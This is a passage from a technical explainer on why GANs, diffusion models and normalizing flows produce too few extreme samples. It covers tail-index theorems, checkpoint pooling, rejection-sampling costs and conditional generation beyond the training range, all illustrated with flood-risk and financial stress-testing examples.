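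Gaussian noise causes this problem in Lipschitz networks generally, not only piecewise linear ones. *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oriol and Miot, 2021) proves that if a Lipschitz network takes any number of Gaussian inputs and its output has a tail index, that index can't be above zero. The proof relies on how far values overshoot a high threshold. In the 1/x² example, values above 10 average 20 and values above 100 average 200, so the ratio of the average to the threshold stays at 2 however high the threshold. For the Gaussian generator, values above 10 average about 11.5 and values above 100 would average about 100.2, so the ratio falls toward 1. Oriol and Miot show that it falls toward 1 for every Lipschitz network with Gaussian noise and an unbounded output, which rules out a heavy tail. They leave open whether the output always has a tail index,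 and how heavy-tailed the noise must be to produce a heavy-tailed output.

Other kinds of generator have the same limit. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) applies a similar theorem to normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that allow exact likelihoods. So training by likelihood doesn't give a model heavy tails, although it does discourage the model from dropping clusters.

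Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extend the result to diffusion models. A diffusion sampler draws fresh noise at many steps, so its output isn't a fixed function of the starting noise. They deal with this by joining the starting noise and all the later noise into one long Gaussian list. The output is then a fixed function of that list, and its maximum slope is at most the product of the maximum slopes of the steps. For a function with maximum slope k and standard Gaussian inputs,

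P(|output − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2k²),

so the tails must eventually be light.

Tam and Dunson tested this on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, where the farthest point in a sample of that size typically lies thousands of units from the centre. Several GANs and a diffusion model matched the centre of the data well but produced no outliers. They also trained a GAN on 4,096 days of returns for two US share indices, the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones, from 2008 to 2024. It reproduced the correlation between the indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones. A bank that used it for stress tests would get crashes in which the two indices realistically fell together, but too few of those crashes would be large.

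### Loss functions that give poor guidance

A generator that can produce heavy tails still needs a loss function that tells it how to adjust them. Many GANs use the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Huster and colleagues point out that this distance can be infinite if the data have no finite mean, which happens when ξ is 1 or more. The same is true of the energy distance,

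2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are real samples, Y and Y′ are generated ones, and E is the average.

The distance calculated from any one batch is finite, but it doesn't converge as batches get larger. It depends heavily on the largest value in the batch, so the training signal can change sharply from one update to the next.

Capping the distance solves that problem, but it leaves outliers with almost no influence on training, even though they remain in the data. Suppose the loss uses d/(10 + d), where d is the ordinary distance between two points. This value can never exceed 1. It is 0.990 at d = 1,000 and 0.999 at d = 10,000, so moving an outlier ten times closer hardly changes the loss. The gradient, which measures how much a small move would reduce the loss, is about 2,500 times weaker at a distance of 1,000 than at a distance of 10.

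Huster and colleagues separated this problem from the limits of the network in one experiment. They built data with 1,000 variables, most of which had no finite mean, and trained the same heavy-tailed generator with two losses. The average tail error was 197 with the ordinary energy distance. It fell to 28 with a version based on a root of the distance, which stays finite for these data but still grows with distance. An ordinary generator with Gaussian noise, which can't produce heavy tails, had an error of 132, so the heavy-tailed generator outperformed it only when trained with the second loss.

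Infinite distances are unlikely to be a problem for the city's engineers, since Belzile and Davison's direct GPD fits for Padova all put ξ below 0.25, far from 1. A standard diffusion model also avoids this problem, because the noise it learns to predict has a finite variance whatever the data look like. But the archive still contains few extreme days.

### When the theorems matter

The theorems about network structure concern tails that are heavy and have no upper limit, so they don't explain why generators produce too few extremes when the data has a natural maximum, as pixel brightness does, or tails no heavier than a bell curve's. In those cases, the most likely cause is that the training data contains few extremes.

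Even for heavy-tailed data, the theorems describe what eventually happens as severity increases, which may be well beyond the level a test needs. The worked example assumed that the generator was already on its last straight piece at the 99th percentile, but a flexible network could bend upward there. With one Gaussian input, the 99th percentile corresponds to z = 2.33 and the 99.9th to z = 3.09. To rise from 10 to 31.6 between those points, the network needs a slope of about 28, compared with 4.3 in the example, and it can have such a slope. To reach 100 at the 99.99th percentile, it would then need a slope of about 109, and the slope would have to keep increasing at higher percentiles. A finite network must stop steepening somewhere, but that could be at the one-in-a-million level.

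How far into the tail a generator can reach depends partly on its size. In the keystroke experiment, Huster and colleagues found that the tails of ordinary GANs became much less accurate as the networks got narrower, probably because a network needs many pieces to imitate a heavy tail. Tam and Dunson are right that no finite network or amount of data removes the limit, but a larger network can push it further out.

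Their result for diffusion models may matter even less in practice. If each of 1,000 sampling steps had a maximum slope of 1.01, the product of those slopes would be about 21,000. A tail that only has to become Gaussian at that scale could look heavy over any range an engineer cares about. The Cauchy experiment suggests that diffusion models can fail at much smaller scales, but Cauchy data are far heavier-tailed than rainfall or share prices.

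In practice, the scarcity of extreme data and the network's structure make each other's effects worse. The network could learn the steep slope between z = 2.33 and z = 3.09 only from days in the top 1 percent, and an archive of 2,557 days has about 26 of them. Beyond the largest recorded value the network has no data, so the shape of the generated tail depends on its structure and on chance in training.

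### Tails that change during training

Diffusion models can miss extremes in rainfall too. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) tested them as fast substitutes for a regional climate model by generating many detailed rainfall maps for the same large-scale weather. In some places, the climate model's rainfall was more extreme than anything in the generated set, especially when the heaviest rain fell in a small area. A conventional network that produced a single best estimate did worse.

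A generator's results for ordinary weather don't reliably show whether it will produce enough extremes. *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (2025) compared GANs, diffusion models and flow matching models (close relatives of diffusion models) for adding fine detail to coarse rainfall maps. The GANs produced too narrow a range of outcomes, though they matched the overall distribution of rainfall better. Most of the models did well on standard measures, but all except two underestimated how much extreme rainfall changes with the climate.

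A diffusion model's tail can also depend on when training stops. Training programs often save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, and users normally generate from just one, such as the last. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diachronic Sample Integration* that using a single checkpoint is risky because the tail receives so little training signal. The tail may still shift every few updates after the bulk of the distribution has settled, so one checkpoint may produce too few extremes and a later one too many.

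Their remedy, Diachronic Sample Integration (DSI), pools samples from many checkpoints. In the main experiments, they trained each model for 3,000 passes through the data and took 20 evenly spaced checkpoints from the last 2,000. They drew 50 samples from each, 1,000 in total, and compared these with 1,000 samples from a single checkpoint. The method needs no extra training and doesn't change the loss.

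Zhao and colleagues tested it on two financial datasets. One came from a simulated market of five assets, two of them heavy-tailed, for which they knew the true risks. The other came from trading in Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and a Nasdaq index fund, divided into 15-minute periods with a price every nine seconds. They trained on November 2019 data and tested on the first week of December.

They ran 65 simple trading strategies on the generated price paths and calculated two risk measures for each. Value-at-Risk at 5 percent is the loss a strategy exceeds in the worst 5 percent of cases, and Expected Shortfall is the average loss in those cases. The table shows the average percentage error in these measures over ten training runs. WGAN is a general-purpose GAN, and TailGAN is designed to reproduce these two measures.

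| Model | Simulated market, one checkpoint | Simulated market, pooled | Real market, one checkpoint | Real market, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 7.7 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 10.6 |
| TailGAN | 5.1 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| WGAN | 17.3 | 16.6 | 29.9 | 28.5 |

Pooling halved the diffusion model's error on both markets. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the pooled figure for the real market as 10.8.) On the simulated market, the error came close to the 3.1 percent that Zhao and colleagues got from 1,000 samples of the true process, which is due to sampling alone. The single-checkpoint model already used a running average of the network's weights, a standard way to smooth out training noise, but this had not been enough to stabilise the tail.

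The improvement was similar further into the tail. At the 1 percent level, pooling cut the diffusion model's error from 9.1 to 4.6 percent on the simulated market and from 27.3 to 12.2 percent on the real one. The correlations between assets and over time stayed about as accurate. Adding checkpoints helped up to about 50, after which the error levelled off. Spacing them further apart helped mainly when there were few.

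Pooling also improved calibration. If a 5 percent Value-at-Risk is right, losses should exceed it about 5 percent of the time. Over 100 trials on simulated data, a test of this rejected the single-checkpoint diffusion model 53.6 percent of the time and the pooled one 20.3 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for estimates from the true process.

Averaging works here for the same reason that averaging repeated measurements does. Zhao and colleagues show that, apart from scaling constants, the expected squared error is approximately

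bias² + variance/K_eff + sampling error.

The bias is the error that all the checkpoints share, and the variance measures how much their errors fluctuate around it. K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints. If the errors of 20 checkpoints are unrelated, K_eff is 20 and pooling divides the variance by 20. If their errors are identical, K_eff is 1 and pooling doesn't reduce the variance.

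This explains why the GANs gained so little from pooling. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 checkpoints of each model. The diffusion model's checkpoints were equivalent to about 191 independent ones, and the variance of their errors was about 17 times the squared bias, so most of the model's tail error was fluctuation that pooling could remove. TailGAN's checkpoints were so similar that 200 were equivalent to only about 30 independent ones. WGAN's errors were mostly in the same direction across checkpoints, and its squared bias was about four times the variance.

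The results are strong evidence that one checkpoint of a diffusion model can misrepresent the tail, but weaker evidence that the pooled model is worth using. Estimating the risks directly from the historical data, without a generator, gave errors of 3.4 percent on the simulated market and 11.4 percent on the real one. The pooled model's error was slightly higher on the simulated market and slightly lower on the real one. A generator can produce new scenarios, which historical data can't, but it added little accuracy on these measures.

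The tests also stop at the worst 1 percent of cases, which is mild compared with a 100-year storm. Pooling helps if some checkpoints produce too many extremes and others too few. If one checkpoint produces 1-in-1,000 storms at a rate of 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 2,000, the pooled rate is 1 in 800, which is closer to the truth than either. Pooling doesn't correct an error that every checkpoint shares, such as producing these storms only once in 10 trillion samples.

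## What it costs to generate until an extreme sample appears

Most ordinary generators produce some extreme maps, but too few, so the city's engineers could keep generating until they have enough, a method called rejection sampling. The engineers choose a requirement, such as total rainfall above a level s. The program draws new latent noise, turns it into a map, computes E(x), and keeps the map only if E(x) is above s. It repeats this until it has as many maps as the engineers want.

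The cost depends on the generator's tail probability q, the chance that one sample meets the requirement. Let m be the average number of draws needed to get one such map. The program always makes at least one draw. With probability 1 − q that draw misses, and since each draw is independent of the others, the program is then back where it started, with another m draws to go on average. So

m = 1 + (1 − q)m,

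which gives m = 1/q.

Individual waits vary widely around this average. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 1,000, the average wait is 1,000 draws, but half of all waits end by the 693rd draw and one in 20 lasts longer than about 3,000. The standard deviation, √(1 − q)/q, is almost as large as the average. Larger requests are more predictable because the standard deviation shrinks relative to the average, to about 1/√k of it for k maps. Getting k maps takes k/q draws on average, so 100 maps would take an average of 100,000 draws, with a standard deviation of about 10 percent.

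A run of n samples with no successes still gives an upper bound on q. If q were 3/n, the chance of n misses in a row would be about 5 percent, so the engineers can be 95 percent confident that q is below about 3/n.

### Why q can differ from τ

Bhatia and colleagues say their baseline, an ordinary GAN with rejection sampling, takes O(1/τ) time, meaning that the time grows in proportion to 1/τ. But the waiting time depends only on q, which describes one trained network, whereas the extremeness probability τ describes real days. The O(1/τ) figure therefore holds only if q stays roughly proportional to τ.

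In the earlier example of data with a 1/x² tail, one real value in 1,000 exceeds 31.6, but a generator with a Gaussian tail exceeds it about once in 10 trillion draws. At 1,500 samples per second, a generator with the right tail would take under a second on average to produce such a value, while the Gaussian one would take about 200 years. A generator can also err in the other direction, which makes rejection sampling fast but storms more common than they should be.

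How far into the tail q stays close to τ depends on the model and the data. If q is zero, generating more samples will never produce an extreme one. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Radial Tail Repair*, trained diffusion models on 25,000 samples from heavy-tailed distributions with 150 variables. The models were reasonably accurate up to about the level that each variable exceeds once in 10,000 samples. Beyond that, they increasingly underproduced extreme values. The training set would have held only two or three values of each variable above that level, so the models seem to have become inaccurate roughly where the data ran out. A plain GAN trained on radio signal strengths did worse. According to *EVT-Based Generative AI for Tail-Aware Channel Estimation* (2026), its samples clustered around common values and failed to cover the extreme tail.

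The most encouraging case is a diffusion-type emulator, a fast substitute for a climate model. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) reports that its extreme values were mostly within 10 percent of the climate model's. But a small error in severity can cause a large error in probability. In the very wet city with ξ = 0.1, the 100-year level is 324 mm. If a generator's values were all 10 percent too low, it would exceed 324 mm only on days that should have had more than 360 mm, which are 2.3 times rarer. Rejection sampling would then take 2.3 times as many draws as 1/τ suggests. The emulator also copies a climate model, so its q could match that model's probability and still be wrong about real weather.

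### What the ExGAN timings imply

Bhatia and colleagues timed their baseline on the US rainfall data. For each τ, they calculated a target severity from a fitted GPD and accepted only maps within 10 percent of that target. The last column of the table shows how long 100 maps would take if the time grew exactly as 1/τ, starting from the time at τ = 0.01.

| τ | Published time for 100 maps | Time if cost grew as 1/τ |
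|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.230 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 0.01 | 7.564 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| 0.001 | no maps in an hour | 76 seconds |
| 0.0001 | no maps in an hour | 12.6 minutes |

Between τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, the time to generate 100 maps grew by a factor of 6.1, instead of the 5 expected if time is proportional to 1/τ. This difference is only weak evidence against the 1/τ rule, because the time varies by about 10 percent from run to run. The evidence is much stronger at τ = 0.001, where the rule predicts about 4,800 maps in an hour and the GAN produced none. Zero maps would be unlikely if the true average were more than three an hour, so the acceptance rate was probably at least 1,500 times lower than the rule predicts.

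The 10 percent band doesn't explain the collapse. It makes the test stricter by excluding maps that overshoot the target by more than 10 percent, but it also includes maps slightly below the target. For a 1/x² tail, the band contains 41 percent as much probability as the whole region above the target, however high the target is. A GAN with the right tail would therefore need more than 1/τ draws, but the number would still grow in proportion to 1/τ.

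The simplest explanation is that the GAN's tail was far thinner than the tail fitted to the data, though this is an inference from the published times, not a measurement of q. Another explanation is that the targets were too high. The GPD fitted in *ExGANRecLoss.py*, a file in the code for the ExGAN paper, has a tail index of 1.33, so the distribution has no finite mean, but direct fits to daily rainfall in Padova all gave tail indices below 0.25.

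The file also gives the GPD's threshold and scale in the units of the network's output, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose −1 stands for a dry cell, 1 stands for the highest depth recorded in any cell, and the threshold marks the wettest 5 percent of days. Rainfall averaged over the whole map would then be about 5 percent of that single-cell record on a 1-in-100 day, 54 percent on a 1-in-1,000 day, and 11 times the record on a 1-in-10,000 day. The baseline's output can't go above 1, so it could never reach the 1-in-10,000 target.

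If the baseline's targets came from this curve, the zero at τ = 0.0001 was unavoidable, and the zero at 0.001 may be due more to an exaggerated target than to a thin tail. Under either explanation, the GAN's chance of meeting the requirement was far below the probability implied by τ, and there was almost no sign of this in the times at 0.05 and 0.01.

### Cheap draws and expensive simulations

Screening on total rainfall needs only the generator and a sum over each map's 4,096 cells. If a GAN makes 1,500 maps per second and its q equals τ, the engineers can get 100 maps at the 100-year level, where τ is 1/36,500, in about 41 minutes. They would discard about 3.65 million maps, but this hardly matters when generation is so fast.

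A diffusion model that takes one second per map would need 42 days for the same job. Using fewer denoising steps would speed it up but can change q. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) found that the error from using a limited number of steps is roughly inversely proportional to that number, and that for a fixed number of steps it is larger for rarer events. A number of steps that seems accurate enough for ordinary days may therefore distort the tail.

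Brute-force sampling has become much more practical where the generator replaces a slow physical model. AI weather emulators run up to 10,000 times faster than traditional models, according to *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), so very long simulations could in principle sample rare events directly. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) describes producing a huge set of simulations "with little difficulty". It was harder to determine whether the emulator could produce very extreme values at all and how the tail of its distribution behaved.

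Finding an extreme sample takes much more computation if the sample must make the system fail. The engineers can't tell from a rainfall map alone whether the city centre floods, so they have to run the water model on every candidate. Suppose each run takes ten minutes and one generated day in 50,000 floods the centre. Finding one flood would take 50,000 runs on average, or nearly a year on one machine.

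Physical simulators have the same problem as generators. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, estimate that sampling a few once-per-century weather events takes hundreds of simulated years. Even moderately rare cases can require too many simulations. In *Physics-informed reservoir characterization from bulk and extreme pressure events* (2026), a study of underground reservoirs, 10,000 simulations yielded only 100 extreme cases, too few to train a model.

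Screening in two stages can save most of this computing time. The engineers could keep only the wettest 0.1 percent of generated maps, which takes no simulation, and then run the water model on those. If 2 percent of them flood the centre, finding each flood takes 50 runs on average, or a little over eight hours. But the engineers would miss any floods caused by moderate rain on saturated ground.

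### Estimating a small failure probability

Finding one failure is much cheaper than measuring how often failures occur. Let p be the chance that one generated scenario makes the system fail. The basic Monte Carlo method runs N independent scenarios, scores each run 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores. One score has variance p(1 − p), so the average has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error,

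√((1 − p)/(Np)).

If a system fails with a small probability p on each run, estimating p from N independent runs gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. If p is one in a million, that means about 100 million runs, or just over three years of computing at one second per run. Estimating p to within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence would require about 384 million runs.

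With far fewer runs, the most likely estimate is zero. *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) gives an example in which random draws from a bell curve estimate the chance of a value below −4.5. The true probability is about 3.4 in a million, and the estimates stayed at zero for samples of up to 100,000. The usual formula for the standard error uses the estimate in place of p, so it also gives zero, and an analyst could mistakenly report a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The correct conclusion from 100,000 runs without a failure is that p is probably below 3 in 100,000.

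The required number of runs rises quickly with severity. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that if p falls exponentially as severity rises, a number of runs that grows only as a power of the severity eventually becomes too small for a useful estimate. In the wet city with ξ = 0, for example, raising the depth of rain at which the defences fail by 46 mm makes failure ten times rarer, so ten times as many runs are needed.

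Subedi and colleagues used the climate emulator described above to look for very hot Julys in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. With the same amount of computing as the steered sampler they propose, only two of 16 ordinary runs produced any July above the highest temperature threshold. To get reference values, they generated about ten million samples. Their rarest combination of heat and dryness had a probability of about 1.4 in 100,000, so that many samples would contain only about 139 cases, giving a relative error of 8.5 percent in the estimated probability.

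All this effort measures p under the generator. More runs reduce the random error, but they don't correct the generator's tail.

### What rejection preserves

Rejection sampling needs no retraining and works with any generator. The extremeness measure can be anything a program can compute, including the output of a flood simulator, and it doesn't have to be differentiable.

Rejection also preserves the generator's mix of extremes. If the generator produces a map x with density p_g(x), the accepted maps, those above the level s, have density p_g(x)/q. They all become more common by the same factor, 1/q, so their relative frequencies don't change. If two thirds of the generator's extreme storms pass north of the river, about two thirds of the accepted ones will too. An acceptance band like the one Bhatia and colleagues used preserves the mix within the band but excludes anything more severe.

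The generator's mix may be wrong. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) warns that variables can depend on one another differently in the tail than in the bulk, and that ordinary generators may not reproduce this. Rejection can't add what the generator never learned, a limitation that *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes for accept-reject methods in general. If a GAN has memorised the two or three worst storms in the archive, the engineers could collect 1,000 accepted maps that all show those same storms.

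### Filtering for realism instead

Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, use rejection for a different purpose, which is to make a GAN's samples more realistic. They use the trained discriminator to estimate the ratio p_d(x)/p_g(x), where p_d is the density of the real data. The program keeps a sample with probability

p_d(x)/(M p_g(x)),

where M is the largest value of the ratio. If the ratio is exact and the generator can produce everything in the data, the kept samples follow the real distribution exactly. In a test with 25 clusters of points, the method raised the share of samples that fell near a cluster from 70 to 90 percent without reducing the number of clusters covered.

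A filter like this could correct the proportion of storms, but it wouldn't produce them any faster. Suppose storms should make up one map in 1,000 but make up only one in 10,000 of a GAN's output, and the rest of its output is right. The ratio is then 10 for storms and about 1 for everything else, so M is 10. The program keeps every storm and about a tenth of the other maps. Storms now make up one in 1,000 of the kept maps, but the GAN still has to generate 10,000 maps for each storm.

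The discriminator would also have to learn that factor of 10 from the two or three real storms in the archive, which are probably too few. Discarding every map with a low ratio is even worse, because a fixed cutoff of this kind underrepresents the tails, as Azadi and colleagues show.

### When rejection is good enough

The engineers can estimate q, the share of generated maps above the 1-in-100 level, with a short pilot run. If about 100 of 10,000 draws exceed that level, q is about 0.01, with an error of roughly 10 percent. They can set the level from the archive, where about 26 of the 2,557 days exceed it, though a count that small has an error of about 20 percent. If the pilot gives a similar share, they have little reason to use a more elaborate method just to save time, since the baseline GAN took less than eight seconds to produce 100 maps at this τ. They would still need to check that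 the storms are varied and have realistic patterns.

At the 100-year level the archive can't provide such a check, and 10,000 draws would most likely include no qualifying maps even from a perfect generator. The engineers can run a longer pilot and decide in advance when to stop. Two million draws take about 22 minutes at 1,500 maps per second, and a generator with the right tail would produce about 55 qualifying maps. If the pilot produces none, q is probably below one in 670,000, at least 18 times smaller than τ, and the engineers should stop sampling and change the generator.

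## Generating at a requested severity

The city's engineers can train a generator that takes the severity they want as an input, instead of waiting for an extreme map. This is called conditional generation. During training, the program gives the network each map with a label, such as the day's rainfall. Afterwards, the engineers supply latent noise and a label, such as 150 mm, and the network returns a map that should have about that much rain. Fresh noise with the same label gives a different storm of the same size.

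The time this takes doesn't depend on how rare the storm is, because a GAN needs one pass per map and a diffusion model needs a fixed number of steps, whatever the label. Bhatia and colleagues used a GAN conditioned on severity to generate 100 maps in 0.002 seconds at every τ from 0.05 to 0.0001. With a diffusion model that takes one second per map, 100 maps at the 100-year level would take 100 seconds instead of 42 days. But the program doesn't check whether a map matches its label. If the engineers discard the mismatches and only one map in five is close enough, they need 500 draws to get 100 maps. The share of good matches may also fall as the requests get more extreme.

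Labels also make it easier to rank scenarios by the system's response. With rejection sampling, the engineers had to run the water model on every candidate map. For a conditional generator, they can run it once for each day in the archive and label that day with its highest water level at the levee. At ten minutes a run, labeling all 2,557 days takes about 18 days on one machine, and the engineers can then request any water level. But if they raise the levee or move a pump, they may have to relabel the archive and retrain the generator.

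A requested severity still has a probability, provided that the engineers take it from the fitted tail. In the very wet city with ξ = 0.1, rainfall exceeds 237 mm about once in 10 years. Of the days above that level, 90 percent stay below the 100-year level of 324 mm, 9 percent fall between 324 mm and the 1,000-year level of 434 mm, and 1 percent are wetter still. Suppose the engineers generate 100 maps for each band, drawing the labels from the fitted curve, and the defences fail on 2, 30 and 90 percent of them. The overall failure rate on days above 237 mm is then

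0.90 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.054,

or about one failure in 185 years. Rejection sampling would need about 36.5 million draws just to fill the top band, even with a perfect generator. The saving is real, but the estimate depends on both the fitted curve and the network's storms at each label being right.

### Conditional GANs

In a conditional GAN, both networks receive the label. The generator turns noise z and a label y into a map G(z, y). The discriminator D receives a map with its label and estimates the probability that the pair is real. Training looks for

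min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, y), y))],

where x is a real map, y is its label and E is the average. The discriminator can reject a perfectly convincing map of a 20 mm day if the label is 150 mm, because real maps with that label look different. The generator therefore has to match the label as well as look real.

This works only where the archive has real pairs to compare. In the very wet city, the wettest day in a seven-year archive would have about 225 mm of rain. If training includes no labels above that, the generator is never trained at 324 mm. If training does include them, every pair with such a label is generated, so the discriminator can reject it from the label alone and the generator learns little about what a real storm of that size looks like. Bhatia and colleagues add a penalty on the gap between the requested and generated rainfall, which still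 works at 324 mm but corrects only the total and not the pattern.

Labels don't solve the shortage of extreme days either. Bhatia and colleagues tested conditioning alone by training a conditional GAN on the whole archive. They compared its extreme maps with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are, so lower is better. The conditional GAN scored 0.0493, compared with 0.0406 for the most extreme maps from the ordinary GAN. The label didn't make the maps more realistic, though the scores varied enough between runs that it may not have made them less so.

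### Conditional diffusion and guidance

A conditional diffusion model receives the label at every denoising step, alongside the noisy map and the noise level. Users often strengthen the label's influence with classifier-free guidance, which *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits to a 2022 paper by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. This method needs a network that works with or without a label. To produce one, the training program replaces the label with a blank in a random share of the examples, as *Pronunciation Editing for Finnish Speech using Phonetic Posteriorgrams* (2025) explains.

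At each sampling step, the program runs the network both ways and combines the results:

guided estimate = unlabelled estimate + γ × (labelled estimate − unlabelled estimate).

The guidance strength γ is 1 for ordinary conditional generation. Suppose that at some step the network estimates 20 mm of rain in a cell without the label and 50 mm with it. With γ = 1 the program uses 50 mm, and with γ = 3 it uses 20 + 3 × 30 = 110 mm, more than the network predicted either way. Later steps may undo some of the excess. (Some papers use w = γ − 1, so a strength of 0 in those papers is a strength of 1 here.)

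Pfrommer and colleagues work out how this affects the samples in a simplified model. Guidance moves each cluster of samples away from the unlabelled average and pulls the samples toward the one the network would produce from zero noise. In one of their examples, the correct labelled values form two bell curves centred on −3 and 3, while the unlabelled output follows a single bell curve centred on 0. Their formula implies that with γ = 3, about 93 percent of samples lie more than 6 from 0, compared with only 0.13 percent of the correct values. Guidance also thins the outer tail of each cluster. A storm generator with the same fault could produce storms that exceed the requested rainfall and vary too little.

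Real image generators behave similarly. Pfrommer and colleagues chose prompts that produced two kinds of image about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. They found that one kind became more common as γ rose, although the other never disappeared. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured recall, the share of the variety in real data that the samples cover, and found that it fell as guidance rose from 3.5 to 7.5. People use moderate guidance because it usually makes individual images look better. At high strengths, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) reports that colours become increasingly saturated and that image quality, agreement with the prompt or similarity to real data declines.

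Some guidance may be fine when the city's engineers only want to find a weakness. If they want to estimate how often the defences fail, keeping γ at 1 is probably safer, because guidance changes the mix of storms at each severity. They may be able to correct for this. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) used a classifier to guide a climate model toward tropical cyclones and recovered accurate odds ratios for the samples. These are still the odds under the model, and according to the paper, a better representation of cyclone strength would improve them.

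### Requests beyond the training range

A network can interpolate a 150 mm day because the archive has both drier and wetter days, but it has to extrapolate to 324 mm, which is 44 percent more than the wettest recorded day. Two networks that fit every day in the archive equally well can still return very different maps for 324 mm.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images simple enough to measure exactly. Diffusion models were trained to draw a circle whose radius was given by the label, using whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew 96.8 percent of circles correctly at unseen radii within that range, but only 51.5 percent at radii of 1 to 4 and 21 to 30. All three training runs succeeded up to 24 pixels and failed from 27. Using eight times as many images or a model about 14 times larger didn't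 extend the range, and guidance didn't remove the limit.

The results also depended on the random seed. Ten training runs that differed only in their seeds were all accurate within the training range. For arrows at angles outside it, four runs had average errors below 2 degrees, while three were off by more than 30 degrees. Sometimes an unfamiliar value for one label also made the model get a familiar label wrong. When Sethi and colleagues requested a position outside the training range, the share of circles with the right size fell from nearly 100 percent to 8.9 percent, although the model could normally draw those sizes.

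A circle is much simpler than a storm, so these numbers don't carry over directly. Zheng and Hasenbein (*SurgeGen*, 2026) ran a more realistic test with 324 maps from a physical simulator of storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, in Galveston Bay, Texas. Each map was labeled with the storm's category, direction and speed, and the tide. In one experiment, the training and test storms covered all categories. In another, they trained the model on Categories 0 to 4 and tested it on Category 5. The table gives the mean squared error in square feet.

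| Method | All categories in training | Category 5 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion from the labels alone | 2.574 | 7.469 |
| Diffusion with a first guess from XGBoost | 0.796 | 20.00 |
| SurgeGen | 0.751 | 5.050 |

SurgeGen makes its first guess with a regression that includes a linear trend, then refines the map with diffusion. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, did almost as well within the training range but had four times the error beyond it, probably because decision trees predict a constant value beyond their training data, while a linear trend keeps rising. Some increase in error is expected because Category 5 surges are higher. But a comparison on familiar storms alone would have shown hardly any difference between the two methods.

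The clearest evidence about extreme weather comes from *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, a model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further. Five copies were trained on all the data for 1979 to 2015. Another five were trained on that data without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this roughly removed cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so five control copies were trained with the same amount of other weather data removed instead. The last ten were trained with strong cyclones removed from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic.

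Sun and colleagues then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The models trained on all the data and the control models forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones barely dropped below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. All the versions did about equally well on ordinary global weather, so this failure did not show up in the usual scores.

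This evidence is indirect because FourCastNet isn't a generator with a severity label. Still, a forecast that starts from an intense storm has far more information than a single severity number provides, and the models' forecasts nevertheless returned to strengths familiar from training. But Sun and colleagues also found that models trained without the strong cyclones from one ocean basin could forecast some of them, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in the other basin. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics didn't help, as a different physical process drives them. The city's engineers might therefore gain more from adding heavy storms of the same type from other regions to the training data than from requesting higher severities.

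In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report better results for StormGen, a diffusion model trained on hourly rainfall in southeast Texas. It takes the first hours of a real storm and a description of the storm wanted, including duration and peak rainfall, and generates the rest. The team withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 versions of each from its opening rainfall and a general "extreme" setting. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 percent of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak, and this share didn't steadily decline for the most severe storms.

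This suggests that some extrapolation is possible, but the opening hours of a real storm may be enough to predict much of what follows. Some withheld storms may also have combined a duration and a peak that each appeared separately in training, which is easier than exceeding both. The paper's methods section doesn't describe the experiment, so it is hard to tell how much either factor matters. For Harvey, StormGen's median rainfall over two Houston catchments was 268 mm in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, and say that its frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return periods.

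### What a failed request looks like

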